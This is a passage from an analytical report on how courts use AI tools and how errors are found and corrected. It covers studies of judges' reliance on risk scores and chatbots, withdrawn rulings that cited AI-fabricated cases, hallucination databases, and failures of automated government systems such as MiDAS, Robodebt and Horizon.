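Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that judges do not seem to over-rely on risk scores. In Virginia, the tool's influence declined over time, whereas one would expect it to grow if judges gradually stopped thinking for themselves. However, high-quality studies cover only a few tools, nearly all in the United States.

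### Default judgments in Los Angeles

If someone sues a person who never responds, a court can rule for the plaintiff without a trial. This default judgment can lead to deductions from the defendant's wages. In debt collection cases at the Superior Court of Los Angeles County, only 6% of defendants respond, so the court's staff attorneys have to find defects that a defendant's lawyer would normally point out. They handle up to 30,000 requests a year and average about four minutes checking each one against more than a dozen legal requirements.

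Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, checked how well this works. They audited 188 default judgments that the court had granted to debt buyers, companies that buy unpaid debts and try to collect them. Trained law students reviewed each case file independently, and the researchers took the majority view of three reviewers on each requirement. They found that:

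- 4% of the cases had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim filed too late
- 10% had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount
- 32% had errors that the plaintiff should have corrected first.

If 4% of 30,000 requests had such serious defects, the court would wrongly grant about 1,200 judgments a year. This estimate is rough because 4% of the sample is only seven or eight cases and the audit covered only debt buyers. In a random sample of about 90 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court had rejected none for failing these requirements.

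The audit measured legal errors by estimating how often judges approve cases that fail a defined set of rules. Such estimates are rare in research on courts. The audit does not show how many people had to pay money they did not owe, since a defendant may really owe a debt even when the debt buyer fails to prove that it owns the debt.

#### An assistant that quotes the file

Worledge and colleagues worked with the court to build a tool for checking these requirements in case files, which average about 55 pages. For each requirement, the software finds the relevant pages and uses GPT-4.1 to pick out quotations or tables that bear on it. The software then searches for each quotation in the original file and discards any it cannot find. This removes invented quotations, but the model can still choose the wrong quotation or misinterpret it. Finally, the model generates an assessment of whether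 the case satisfies the requirement, with an explanation that links to the quoted passages.

Worledge and colleagues tested the assistant with 66 law students. After 80 minutes of training, half reviewed cases with the assistant and half without it, with up to ten minutes per case. The students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 25.9% faster. The researchers describe the accuracy gain as a 6.0% improvement because accuracy without the assistant was about 88%. The effect looks larger when measured by errors, since the average error rate across the seven requirements was about 12% without the assistant and 6% with it.

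The assistant alone was right about 93% of the time, about one percentage point less than the students who used it. This differs from the average result that Vaccaro and colleagues found, but the gap was not statistically significant. The students may have done better because they could check a quotation faster than they could find it themselves.

Students still followed some wrong advice on requirements that unassisted students judged correctly. This over-reliance appeared across requirements but affected few cases, and students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. They gained more from following good advice than they lost from following bad advice.

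#### Which errors the assistant prevented

The average improvement combines two effects that matter to different people. Failing to spot a defect harms the defendant, while finding a defect that does not exist delays a valid claim:

| What the defect should lead to | Defective cases | Caught without AI | Caught with AI | Sound cases passed without AI | Sound cases passed with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
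| Refusal | 11 | 73% | 82% | 82% | 91% |
| A smaller judgment | 18 | 61% | 94% | 93% | 91% |
| Correction by the plaintiff | 44 | 86% | 89% | 69% | 82% |

The assistant clearly helped students notice when the plaintiff asked for too much money. For the most serious defects, the improvement from 73% to 82% is one more case out of eleven. Much of the overall gain came from students raising fewer false alarms.

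This limits how far the experiment's results apply to the court, because court staff rarely reject anything, while the students rejected too much. A tool that made staff less suspicious would increase the number of wrongful judgments, even if it raised the overall share of correct decisions. Worledge and colleagues point out that the tool could also help staff catch more defects than it helped the students catch, because staff currently miss so many.

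The students also had a checklist of requirements, which the court's standard procedure does not provide, and more than twice as much time as court staff. With only four minutes, people without AI would probably miss more defects, so the assistant could help more. But people with AI would have less time to open the quotations and might accept more of the assistant's mistakes. Court staff also have months of experience that the students lacked, and may come to trust the tool more or less with long use. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court.

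The answers used to mark the students' work were also uncertain. Two trained reviewers initially agreed on the date of last payment and the time limit for suing in 90% of cases or slightly fewer. Students with the assistant scored 88% on the same requirement, so some of their answers marked wrong may have been reasonable disagreements.

Changing defendants' names to ones associated with different races and genders had almost no effect on the assistant's accuracy. These requirements are mostly about dates, amounts and documents, which leave less room for bias than a judgment about someone's character. Other information, such as addresses, could still introduce bias.

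### A chatbot for judges in Pakistan

Pakistan has fewer than two judges per 100,000 people, compared with 22 in the European Union. *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) tested whether a chatbot called JudgeGPT could help Pakistani judges. The chatbot uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches about 128,000 judicial opinions and 943 statutes from Pakistan before answering. Its footnotes link to the passages it found.

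The trial included 1,559 judges, about half of the country's trial judges. Mehmood and colleagues randomly assigned 1,197 to receive JudgeGPT with training in using it. Another 180 received JudgeGPT with a general course on technology and law, and 182 received only the general course. The training taught judges to use the tool for tasks such as editing and summarising, and to check its answers against the sources.

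Training greatly increased judges' use of the tool. Compared with the group without access, judges who had the specific training logged in about 56 more times and sent 212 more prompts, while those who had access but only the general course logged in about ten more times and sent 25 more prompts. The training also shifted use towards editing and summarising, and away from open-ended legal questions, where a model is more likely to invent an answer. This was probably a good change, though the models that Xie and colleagues tested often left important limitations out of their summaries.

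About 60% of prompts asked for information, such as an explanation of a law or procedure. In roughly another fifth, the judge had already decided what she wanted and asked JudgeGPT to write, edit or format it. The remaining fifth asked it to do more of the judge's own work, such as assessing what the right decision was or writing an order with little input. Most prompts did not delegate a decision, but enough did for the quality of the chatbot's judgment to matter.

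#### More resolved cases

JudgeGPT was associated with 6.3% more resolved cases. Mehmood and colleagues estimated this by comparing 118 districts according to the share of their judges who had received JudgeGPT and the specific training in March 2024. They could not compare the three groups of judges on this measure because Pakistan's court records give totals only for each district. In the median district, the share was about 20%. They estimated that such a district resolved 1,848 more cases in 2024 than it would have if none of its judges had received both, compared with an average of about 29,200 cases a year.

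If all the extra cases came from the 20% of judges with the tool, those judges must have resolved almost a third more cases than before. The average judge in the trial decided 115 cases a month, so that would be more than 400 extra cases a year. Yet judges with the specific training had sent only a little over 200 prompts each by their fortieth week. A tool used mostly for explaining and editing seems unlikely to produce nearly two extra resolved cases per prompt.

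The effect may be smaller than 6.3%, or something else may have contributed to it. Participation was voluntary, so the share of a district's judges who received JudgeGPT depended partly on how many had signed up, which was not random. A district with many enthusiastic judges might have improved anyway. Mehmood and colleagues found no important differences between more and less exposed districts before the trial, which makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out. They had only one year of court records after the training and had not planned to use them when they registered the trial.

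Some judges in the group without JudgeGPT probably used ordinary chatbots, so the study also did not compare AI with no AI. About 55% of that group said they often used generative AI, and software that detects AI writing classified about 15% of the text in their opinions as AI-generated. That share was an estimated 8.5 percentage points higher for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training.

#### Can appeals and text ratings show whether rulings are correct?

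Resolving cases faster is useful only if the rulings do not get worse. Mehmood and colleagues estimate that JudgeGPT saved about $38 for each dollar spent, but they assign the same value to a wrongly decided case as to a correct one. They checked the quality of rulings mainly through appeals and the text of judicial opinions.

The appeal rate fell slightly in districts with more JudgeGPT users, by less than 1% of its average of about 19 appeals per 1,000 resolved cases. This is some evidence against a sharp drop in quality. If the extra cases had led to appeals twice as often as other cases, the rate in the median district would have risen by about one appeal per 1,000, and the data make an increase of that size unlikely.

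But an appeal shows that someone was dissatisfied and had the means to act, not that the ruling was wrong. In the Los Angeles audit, 4% of judgments should never have been granted, but few of the defendants were likely to appeal, since most such defendants never answer the lawsuit. Fewer appeals could also mean that AI made opinions more persuasive without making them more accurate. The 2024 records would also miss any later appeals against rulings made late in the year.

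A reversal would be better evidence of error than an appeal, because another judge has reviewed the ruling and found a problem. Mehmood and colleagues could not yet observe reversals, which may take years. Their figures cover only appeals within the trial courts, not those to the provincial High Courts. Even reversal rates would miss errors that nobody appealed, and would include cases in which two judges reasonably disagreed.

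For the text comparison, the researchers collected opinions that judges had submitted during the courses. A language model compared each judge's opinions from before and after the training on clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. It rated the later opinions higher in about 59% of comparisons for judges with JudgeGPT and the specific training, and 42% for judges without JudgeGPT. The analysis included only 259 judges, and one of the study's statistical tests could not rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

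Two experienced Pakistani lawyers also compared a sample of opinions. Their combined view matched the model's choice 70.6% of the time, about as often as they agreed with each other (73.0%), but the lawyers' disagreements show how subjective the task is. A language model may also rate writing more highly when a similar model has polished it.

These ratings cannot establish that a ruling is correct. An opinion can be clear and well organised yet omit a witness who contradicted its conclusion, and a reader without the case file will not notice. AI is particularly good at writing fluently, so fluency becomes a weaker sign of careful work once judges use it. To measure correctness, researchers could ask lawyers to check a random sample of rulings against the full case files, as Worledge and colleagues did in Los Angeles. This would be slower, and harder in disputed cases where the law provides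 no checklist.

### Jurors and lay people deciding on parole

In Japan, citizens sit with professional judges in serious criminal trials and help decide the sentence. *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025) examines whether such citizens would defer more to a human judge or to an AI system.

Participants read about a killing and chose a sentence on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). In the first experiment, a woman had killed either a husband who abused her or a chronically ill husband she was fed up with. In the second, a man had killed his mother, either because she was dying of cancer and wanted to die, or because she was pressing him to leave home. Half the participants read that the judge recommended prison and the AI system a suspended sentence, and the other half read the reverse.

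Participants were much more lenient when there were mitigating circumstances. The average answer was 3.4 instead of 5.2 in the first experiment, and 3.6 instead of 6.0 in the second. Which adviser had recommended prison made no significant difference.

Watamura and colleagues interpret this result as equal deference to the judge and the AI, but participants may instead have ignored both. The two recommendations always pointed in opposite directions, so equal influence would cancel out and look the same as no influence. A group in which the judge and the AI agreed could show whether the recommendations mattered at all. A group that received no advice would not distinguish the two explanations.

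The researchers also excluded anyone who answered any of three questions about the story incorrectly, which left 787 of 1,735 people in the first experiment and 860 of 1,731 in the second. People who read carefully may be less likely to rely on either adviser. Unlike jurors in a real trial, participants did not discuss the case with other jurors or a judge.

#### Warnings that an AI system may be biased

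*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a warning about bias could make decisions fairer. The researchers asked 48 non-experts in the United States to grant or deny parole to people described in short profiles. The profiles used real criminal histories, which the researchers copied with different races and sexes so that each group had the same rate of reoffending.

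Each participant made some decisions alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart showing how biased the AI supposedly was. The AI was not real. The researchers chose the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts at random.

Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions, but the average difference between a participant's accuracy on Black and white candidates fell from 26.6 percentage points without AI to 11.1 with the recommendation and chart. Daish and colleagues found similar declines in most of their other measures of race and sex bias, and concluded that the charts made people fairer.

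There is a simpler explanation. Participants made eight decisions alone, sixteen with recommendations and 32 with the charts. With only four Black and four white candidates, one additional mistake about a member of either group changes the accuracy for that group by 25 points. With sixteen of each, it changes it by about six. Random mistakes therefore produce much larger gaps when there are fewer decisions, even if the person treats everyone alike:

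| | No AI | AI recommendation | Recommendation and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per person | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Average accuracy gap between races | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Average gap expected from chance alone, at 60% accuracy | About 27 points | About 19 points | About 14 points |

The gaps were no larger than an unbiased group would have produced by chance. Daish and colleagues ran a simulation beforehand and concluded that the different numbers of decisions would not distort their results, but the last row of the table suggests that they did. The experiment does not show whether warnings about bias work.

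The study provides better evidence on how readily people accept advice. Participants agreed with the unexplained recommendations 58.9% of the time. Each type of candidate appeared equally often with both recommendations, so people who ignored the advice would have agreed with it about 50% of the time. A single line of text therefore influenced some decisions even though it was as likely to be wrong as right. Adding the charts lowered agreement to 56.6%, which was not a significant change.

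### A number to weigh or a draft to adopt

Judges in Wisconsin and Virginia often overrode risk scores, but two US federal judges issued rulings in 2025 that relied on cases an AI tool had invented. One explanation for the difference is that judges have to weigh a score against other information, but can adopt a draft ruling as their own.

A judge's inattention can look like independence or over-reliance, depending on the kind of AI advice she receives. If she ignores a risk score, her own decision stands, but if she signs an AI draft without checking it, the AI's text stands. The Dane County results fit this explanation. Judges agreed with the score almost as often when they could not see it as when they could, so many of their overrides were probably decisions they would have made anyway, not the result of examining the score and finding it wrong.

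A judge can also compare a risk score with her own opinion of whether the defendant is dangerous, which she can form before she sees the score. But she is unlikely to have an opinion about whether an unfamiliar case exists, so a citation to it won't conflict with anything she believes unless she looks it up.

The form of the output cannot fully explain these results, though. The Los Angeles assistant wrote explanations, and the law students still caught most of its mistakes. They had to record a decision on each requirement and could check a quotation in seconds. The participants in the parole experiment received only a bare recommendation, which they had no way to check, and it influenced them even though it was worthless. These examples suggest that text is safer when people must decide on each part of it themselves and can easily verify what it says.

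We should also be careful about comparing overrides with invented cases. Researchers counted overrides across many decisions, including many in which the advice was good. The federal rulings became known because something had gone wrong, and nobody has counted how many AI drafts judges checked and corrected before signing. In both federal cases, a member of the judge's staff used the AI, and a judge who trusts her clerk's work may not know that she is relying on AI.

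Researchers could test whether the form of AI advice matters by giving half of a group of judges a recommendation with short reasons and the other half a complete draft ruling, with the same mistakes in both. If form matters, the judges with drafts should accept more of the mistakes. Researchers could then give some judges in each group links to the relevant pages of the record. If judges accept mistakes in drafts mainly because drafts are tedious to check, the links should help the judges with drafts most.

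## How errors are found and corrected

A wrong ruling stands unless someone notices the mistake, has a reason to pursue it and can prove it to a court with the power to change the result. The difficulty depends on the kind of error. An innocent prisoner knows that his conviction is wrong but may need decades to prove it. Lawyers can prove within minutes that a cited case does not exist, if they think to check. A defendant with a wrong risk score may have no way to discover or prove the error.

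### Misjudged facts

When a jury believes a mistaken eyewitness, the defendant's denial does little to correct the error, since guilty people also say they are innocent. An appeal rarely helps. Appeals courts mainly check whether the trial judge applied the law correctly, and they usually accept the jury's view of the facts because the jury saw the witnesses.

*Judging Innocence* (Garrett, 2008) examined how appeals courts had treated the first 200 people in the United States whom DNA tests later cleared. Of the 133 whose appeals led to written decisions, 14% won a reversal. Excluding death penalty cases, the figure was 9%, compared with 10% for similar prisoners whom DNA tests had not cleared. The courts apparently could not tell the innocent prisoners from the others. Even a reversal could lead to a new trial and a second conviction.

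Correcting a factual error therefore usually takes new evidence, such as a DNA test or a witness who withdraws his testimony, and someone willing to spend years looking for it. In the death penalty cases that Gross and colleagues studied, exoneration took ten years on average. The National Registry of Exonerations, which records US cases of all kinds, counted 147 exonerations in 2024. The people exonerated had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison.

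These averages cover only the errors that someone found. They also overrepresent serious crimes, because a man who spends 60 days in jail for a theft he did not commit will be free before a lawyer could reopen his case, and then has little reason to pay a lawyer to do so. Courts may correct factual errors much less often in minor cases than in serious ones, even though they decide far more minor cases.

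### Two withdrawn rulings

Fabricated citations are much easier to prove, and opposing lawyers have reasons to look for them, sometimes financial ones. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) describes an Illinois case in which a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500 to the firm that found fake citations in their filing.

A fabrication that first appears in a ruling is harder to stop because the parties don't see the ruling before it takes effect. Only the judge's staff can catch it in time. Shira Scheindlin, a former federal judge, says in ABA Journal's *Who—or what—is to blame for 2 federal judges' error-filled withdrawn opinions?* that most judges have law clerks write first drafts, and that in her court she carefully reviewed and edited each one. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that had not gone through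 this review.

Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a securities lawsuit against the company CorMedix on June 30. Senator Charles Grassley, who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, later asked him to explain the errors in his opinion. As Grassley (2025) recounts, defence lawyers had told the judge that the opinion:

- attributed two statements to the defendants that they denied making
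- quoted earlier decisions that did not contain the quotations
- reported that courts had let some lawsuits proceed when they had actually dismissed them.

The lawyers wrote to Neals on July 22, and he withdrew the opinion the next day. Damien Charlotin, a researcher who tracks such cases, told The Washington Times (2025) that the errors were found when lawyers tried to cite the opinion in a different case. If so, they were found partly by luck, because another case happened to raise a similar question within three weeks.

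In August, Neals issued a new opinion that again refused to dismiss the lawsuit. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, against his rules, and that his staff had published an early draft by mistake. He said the draft had not gone through the usual review, which includes software for checking citations.

Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi made his errors in a temporary order of July 20 that blocked a state ban on diversity programmes in public schools. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order listed 11 plaintiffs and two defendants who were not parties to the case. In a separate letter to Wingate, Grassley (2025) wrote that the order also misquoted the state law and relied on declarations by four people who appeared nowhere in the case.

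The state's lawyers pointed out the errors, and Wingate replaced the order on July 23. At first he called the mistakes "clerical". In October, Wingate (2025) explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order, and that an unreviewed version had gone onto the court's public record. He said that a second clerk would now check every draft and that staff would attach printed copies of all cited cases.

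The replacement order still cited a case that did not exist, and Wingate made the order part of a longer-lasting injunction in August 2025. According to the appeals court's ruling, as quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the fake citation was discovered only at oral argument. Vance and Bose (2026), in *Federal appeals court weighs Mississippi DEI ban*, date the argument to August 31, 2026, more than 13 months after the supposed correction. By then the state had good reason to look for mistakes, and the judge knew that AI had produced some of them.

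On October 22, 2026, the appeals court overturned the injunction and gave the case to another judge, as the Los Angeles Times' *Federal appeals court clears way for Mississippi schools to enforce DEI ban* (2026) reports. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) explains that the court did not accept Wingate's claim that the errors had not affected his core reasoning. The court also criticised his reading of the law, so the invented citation was not the only reason for the reversal.

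Both judges removed their original rulings from public view to prevent anyone from citing them. This protects later litigants but makes the errors harder to study. News From The States reports that Wingate backdated his replacement order and that the state asked him to restore the original so the appeals court would have a complete record.

### Orders that lawyers drafted

In many courts a lawyer drafts an order for the judge to sign, so a fabricated citation can pass from a lawyer's file into a ruling without the judge or her staff using AI. This seems to have happened in the Georgia case *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025). A woman asked a trial court to reopen her divorce, and the court refused in an order that relied on two nonexistent cases. Her former husband's lawyer appears to have drafted the order. She pointed out the fake cases on appeal, and the lawyer responded with a brief in which 11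 of the 15 citations were bogus. The appeals court cancelled the order, sent the case back and fined the lawyer $2,500.

A similar mistake in California had a different result. ABA Journal's *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* describes a dispute between former partners over visits with their dog. One side's lawyer cited two fake cases in a letter. The other side's lawyer didn't notice and repeated them in a proposed order, which the trial judge adopted. Her client then appealed over the fake cases. The appeals court agreed that relying on them was an error but left the ruling in place because the client's own lawyer had drafted the order and never objected.

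The trial judges made nearly the same legal error, but only the Georgia court's order was overturned. Finding an error does not guarantee that a court will correct it. The California rule gives lawyers a strong incentive to check their drafts, but their clients bear the consequences when they do not.

### A judgment and an arbitration award in Quebec

The Canadian newspaper La Presse reported in March 2026 that a Quebec Superior Court judgment cited nonexistent cases. The judgment ordered payment of more than $120 million in a commercial fraud case, according to National Magazine's *Where’s the source for this?* The defendants are appealing and allege that the judgment includes fake Supreme Court of Canada decisions. Nobody has confirmed that anyone used AI to write it. The report still created a sense of urgency among Quebec's judges, who were preparing guidelines on AI, according to The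 Canadian Press' *Quebec courts say generative AI cannot replace judges’ reasoning* (2026).

When large sums are at stake, the losing side has good reason to check every citation. But showing that a cited case does not exist may not win an appeal, because the evidence and the genuine cases could still support the result.

A private arbitrator's decision in Quebec was harder to challenge, because courts there cannot overturn an arbitrator's decision merely because he misread the law. Droit-inc's *Hallucinations juridiques* (2026) describes how an arbitrator rejected a $1.225 million claim as too late, citing only authorities that did not exist. The Superior Court annulled his decision anyway, reasoning that the parties had chosen him for his expertise and that he had given up his role by relying on invented material. Arbitration Matters' *Québec* notes that the question was not whether using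 AI was itself a reason to annul the decision.

In a comment posted under his name below the Droit-inc article, the arbitrator said he had written the whole decision himself and had completed his reasoning before adding the references. If that is true, the fabricated citations led to the correction of a decision they had not influenced. If an arbitrator had reached the same result by misreading a real case, the decision would have been safe from review.

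### Lawyers who miss an opponent's fake cases

US courts now fault lawyers who fail to notice an opponent's fabricated citations. ABA Journal describes a California appeal in which the court fined a lawyer $10,000 for filing fabricated citations but refused to make him pay the other side's legal fees, partly because the opposing lawyers had not alerted the court to them. A Minnesota court called it "troubling" that a lawyer had not checked his opponent's citations, but did not punish him for it.

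This gives lawyers a reason to check their opponents' citations, which should expose more fabrications before a judge relies on them. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects that punishing lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be a "slippery slope". Clients also pay for the hours their lawyers spend on these checks, and a person without a lawyer may be unable to do them at all. The rule offers no protection in debt cases where nobody appears for the defendant.

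Judges do some of the checking too. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of the Quebec Superior Court, told Canadian Lawyer magazine that courts may now have to verify every citation they receive. *L'IA et les tribunaux* (Vernier, 2026) reports her view that a fabricated citation is more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. David Masuhara, a judge in British Columbia, told National Magazine that he asks for the full text of each decision, since someone who has to find the text will usually discover that the case is fake. Even this can fail, as it did in *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case in which the lawyers gave the court copies of the decisions they had cited, and ChatGPT had invented the copies as well.

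### What the recorded cases can show

Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is the best-known public list of court decisions about AI hallucinations. It had 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most are decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, rather than wrong rulings. A few involve unconfirmed allegations of AI use. When the list had nearly 250 entries in August 2025, only four involved judges' own rulings, including the two US opinions withdrawn in July and the Georgia order.

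In October 2026, Vaquill AI (2026), a company that sells legal data, counted the US entries by the type of person involved. Of 1,492 entries, 885 involved people without lawyers and 587 involved lawyers. About 20 involved neither, and only some of those involved judges.

The list cannot provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings and rulings used AI or how many fabrications went unnoticed. Suppose lawyers file 1,000 briefs containing fake cases in one year and courts catch 10% of them. The next year, lawyers file 400 such briefs and courts catch half. The number of recorded cases would double from 100 to 200 while the number of bad briefs fell by 60%. Pressure on lawyers to check their opponents' citations could produce such an increase.

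The recent decline is also uncertain. Robert reports 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin credits better AI tools, which is plausible, but he is still adding older cases. His total rose by 150 between October 12 and November 23, but by then he had recorded only 117 cases for the fourth quarter, so at least 33 of the additions were from earlier quarters. The third-quarter figure may still rise. Newer tools may also be inventing fewer cases and misdescribing more real ones, which is harder to catch.

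Even the size of the problem is open to interpretation. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit (2026), the appeals court that later overturned Wingate's injunction, cited Charlotin's database when it described fabricated citations as an increasing problem with "no sign of abating". Charlotin told Robert in November that there were not many cases, all things considered. Both views are consistent with the database, because its 2,334 cases could be a large or small share of the total.

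The same problem affects comparisons between groups. Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026) reports that 83% of the Canadian decisions in a similar count involved people without lawyers. These people may rely on AI more or check it less, but they may also be caught more often because a lawyer on the other side reads their filings. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* (2026) points out that such data include only the errors that judges catch and write about.

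### Wrong scores

A risk score can be wrong because someone entered the wrong facts or because the formula is inaccurate. A defendant who sees the inputs may notice a factual mistake but still be unable to prove that it mattered. *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (Wexler, 2017) describes Glenn Rodríguez, a New York prisoner who was refused parole despite a nearly perfect record of rehabilitation. He found an error in an input to his COMPAS risk score. The company behind COMPAS kept the weights secret, so he couldn't show how much the error had raised his score, and he couldn't persuade anyone to correct it.

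When the formula itself is inaccurate, a defendant cannot tell from his own case. If he is given a 35% risk of rearrest and stays out of trouble, that does not prove the score was too high, because most people with a true risk of 35% are not rearrested. Finding the error requires comparing the predicted risk with the actual rearrest rate among many people with the same score. The court or the company may have the records to do this, but a defendant rarely does, and neither institution has much reason to look for a mistake that nobody has complained about.

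The time it takes to correct such an error varies. A court might find the error through the next validation study, or it might keep using the formula for years if nobody commissions one.

### Automated errors on a large scale

Three government failures show how long an error can last, and how institutions respond, when a computer makes the same kind of mistake in thousands of cases. The systems were conventional automated software, not modern AI, so their error rates are not evidence of how often a language model or a new risk score would be wrong.

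In 2013, Michigan introduced a system called MiDAS to detect fraud in unemployment claims. It compared claimants' information with employers' records and could issue fraud accusations without human review. People who missed its questionnaires, which often went to online accounts they no longer used, could be found guilty by default. The state then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and took money from wages and tax refunds.

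*Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (Charette, 2018) reports that a later review found 85% of the 40,195 fully automated fraud findings were wrong. Staff had taken some part in another 22,589 findings, and 44% of those, about 10,000, were also wrong. Human involvement may have reduced the error rate, although staff may simply have handled different kinds of cases.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began as a pilot in 2015, was used to find people who had been overpaid benefits. It took a person's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. A woman might have earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while receiving benefits. The scheme would calculate her income as A$1,000 every fortnight and demand repayment unless she could produce old payslips to prove otherwise.

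Some people appealed, and in 2017 members of a government tribunal ruled that this method could not establish a debt. The government didn't challenge those rulings in a higher court, the tribunal didn't publish its decisions at that level, and the scheme continued for everyone else. The government finally conceded in November 2019, after Deanna Amato took it to the Federal Court, that a debt based on averaging was unlawful.

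The UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, built by Fujitsu, sometimes showed shortfalls at local branches where no money was missing. The Post Office made branch managers pay the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting. Courts accepted Horizon's output as evidence. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary, and the managers had no access to the technical records that might have provided it. Some pleaded guilty to avoid prison.

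| | MiDAS | Robodebt | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Began | 2013 | 2015 | 1999 |
| People affected | Over 40,000 false fraud findings | About 433,000 people with unlawful debts | More than 900 people convicted |
| Main official finding of error | State review in 2017 | Government concession in 2019 | High Court judgment in 2019 |
| Later redress | $20 million settlement in 2022 | Refunds announced in 2020 | First convictions overturned in 2020, most others by an Act of Parliament in 2024 |

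In all three cases, the people affected quickly noticed that something was wrong, but each knew only what had happened to them. The Post Office told some branch managers that nobody else was having problems with Horizon, which made each complaint look like an excuse. The pattern became easier to see when journalists and lawyers collected the complaints, and 555 people eventually joined the lawsuit that led to the 2019 judgment.

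Horizon also shows the limits of relying on a human judge to catch a computer's mistakes. The judges and juries read the evidence correctly, but they trusted a source that was wrong, and the defendants could not prove it was wrong. Courts have convicted people on faulty laboratory results in much the same way.

### One error repeated many times

Correlated errors can be easier or harder to correct than scattered ones. Imagine that a court decides 100,000 cases a year. Separate human reviewers err in 5% of them, and the errors are spread evenly. A shared system errs in only 3%, but every error is against the same type of litigant, such as people with irregular incomes, who account for 10,000 of the cases:

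| Wrong decisions per year | Separate reviewers | Shared system |
|---|---|---|
| Against people with irregular incomes | 500 of 10,000 (5%) | 3,000 of 10,000 (30%) |
| Against everyone else | 4,500 of 90,000 (5%) | 0 of 90,000 |
| Total | 5,000 | 3,000 |

A supporter of the system can point out that it makes 3,000 mistakes while the reviewers make 5,000, and that the court could correct all 3,000 after a single discovery. An engineer can change the formula, and the court can search its records for everyone affected. The reviewers' mistakes may each have a different cause, so no single discovery would let the court correct them all.

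But until someone investigates, all 3,000 errors each year affect the same kind of people, who are six times as likely to receive a wrong decision as they would be with human reviewers. An appeal may not help if the appeals court also trusts the system, and running the system again would not reveal the error.

The time until discovery therefore matters as much as the error rate. If engineers fixed the flaw after one year and the system then made no more mistakes, it would have wronged 3,000 people with irregular incomes, as many as human reviewers would have wronged in six years. After six years, the group as a whole would be better off with the system. If discovery took 20 years, roughly as long as it took with Horizon, the group would need 120 years to come out ahead, and the people who benefited would not be the ones who had been harmed.

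### Auditing an algorithm and auditing a judge

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to find, and much of the argument applies to other errors. When a judge treats two similar people differently, an investigator can ask her why, but she may not know her real reasons or may not admit them. The people who build an algorithm have to choose what it predicts, which data it learns from and which inputs it uses. If they keep records of those choices, an investigator can examine each one. The investigator can also change a single input, such as a defendant's neighbourhood, and see how the prediction changes.

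This argument is strong for a risk score with stored data and a fixed formula, but weaker for a chatbot. Judicial guidelines described by ABA Journal warn that the same prompt can produce different responses at different times. An investigator may also not know which prompt a clerk used, and the company may have replaced the model since then.

The main objection is that people can inspect an algorithm only if they have access to it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a defendant objected before Wisconsin's Supreme Court that he could not see how COMPAS had calculated the score used at his sentencing. The court allowed judges to keep using such scores with written warnings about their limits, and he never got to examine the formula. The Horizon defendants had a similar problem because the organisations they accused of error held the technical records.

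Kleinberg and his co-authors accept this condition and argue that the law should require institutions to keep the data and the algorithm and make them available for examination. An investigator needs the formula and also needs to know what happened to the people it scored. In bail cases, the investigator would still lack outcomes for people whom judges detained.

Human decisions can also be audited. Worledge and colleagues found errors in Los Angeles default judgments by having several people reread the files, without knowing what the original reviewers were thinking. But when the judgment is about whether a witness told the truth, rereading the file may show only that two people disagree.

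## Who answers for an error

Correcting a wrong ruling does not settle who answers for it. A common objection to AI in court is that nobody can hold a machine accountable. Being accountable can mean at least four things: having to give reasons for a decision, accepting that a higher court can reverse it, facing discipline for how one made it, or compensating the people it harmed. Nobody can discipline an AI system or make it pay compensation, but human judges also rarely face discipline for their mistakes and almost never pay for them.

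### What human judges owe

Judges usually explain contested rulings, and a US federal judge who jails a defendant before trial must do so in writing. But juries convict and acquit without giving reasons, and appeals courts sometimes uphold a ruling in one line. Written reasons can also differ from the real ones, as may happen when a judge discusses thirteen factors in a trademark case but relies on two.

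A language model can write reasons for any result, but those reasons may have little to do with why the judge decided as she did. If she decides first and has a model write the explanation, the losing party may have to appeal against arguments that never occurred to her. *Don't use artificial intelligence in reasons for decision* (Blake, 2026) reports that Quebec's Superior Court named other risks when it set aside an arbitrator's decision in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*, including invented references and a rigid logic unsuited to discretionary decisions. GPT-4o could fairly be called rigid in the war crimes experiment, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus had the opposite fault when they gave way to every standard counterargument.

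A reversal changes the ruling but usually has no consequence for the judge beyond some embarrassment. In most cases the losing party has to show that the error could have affected the result. That requirement is the same however the judge made the mistake, so a ruling she drafted with AI is as open to reversal as one she wrote herself.

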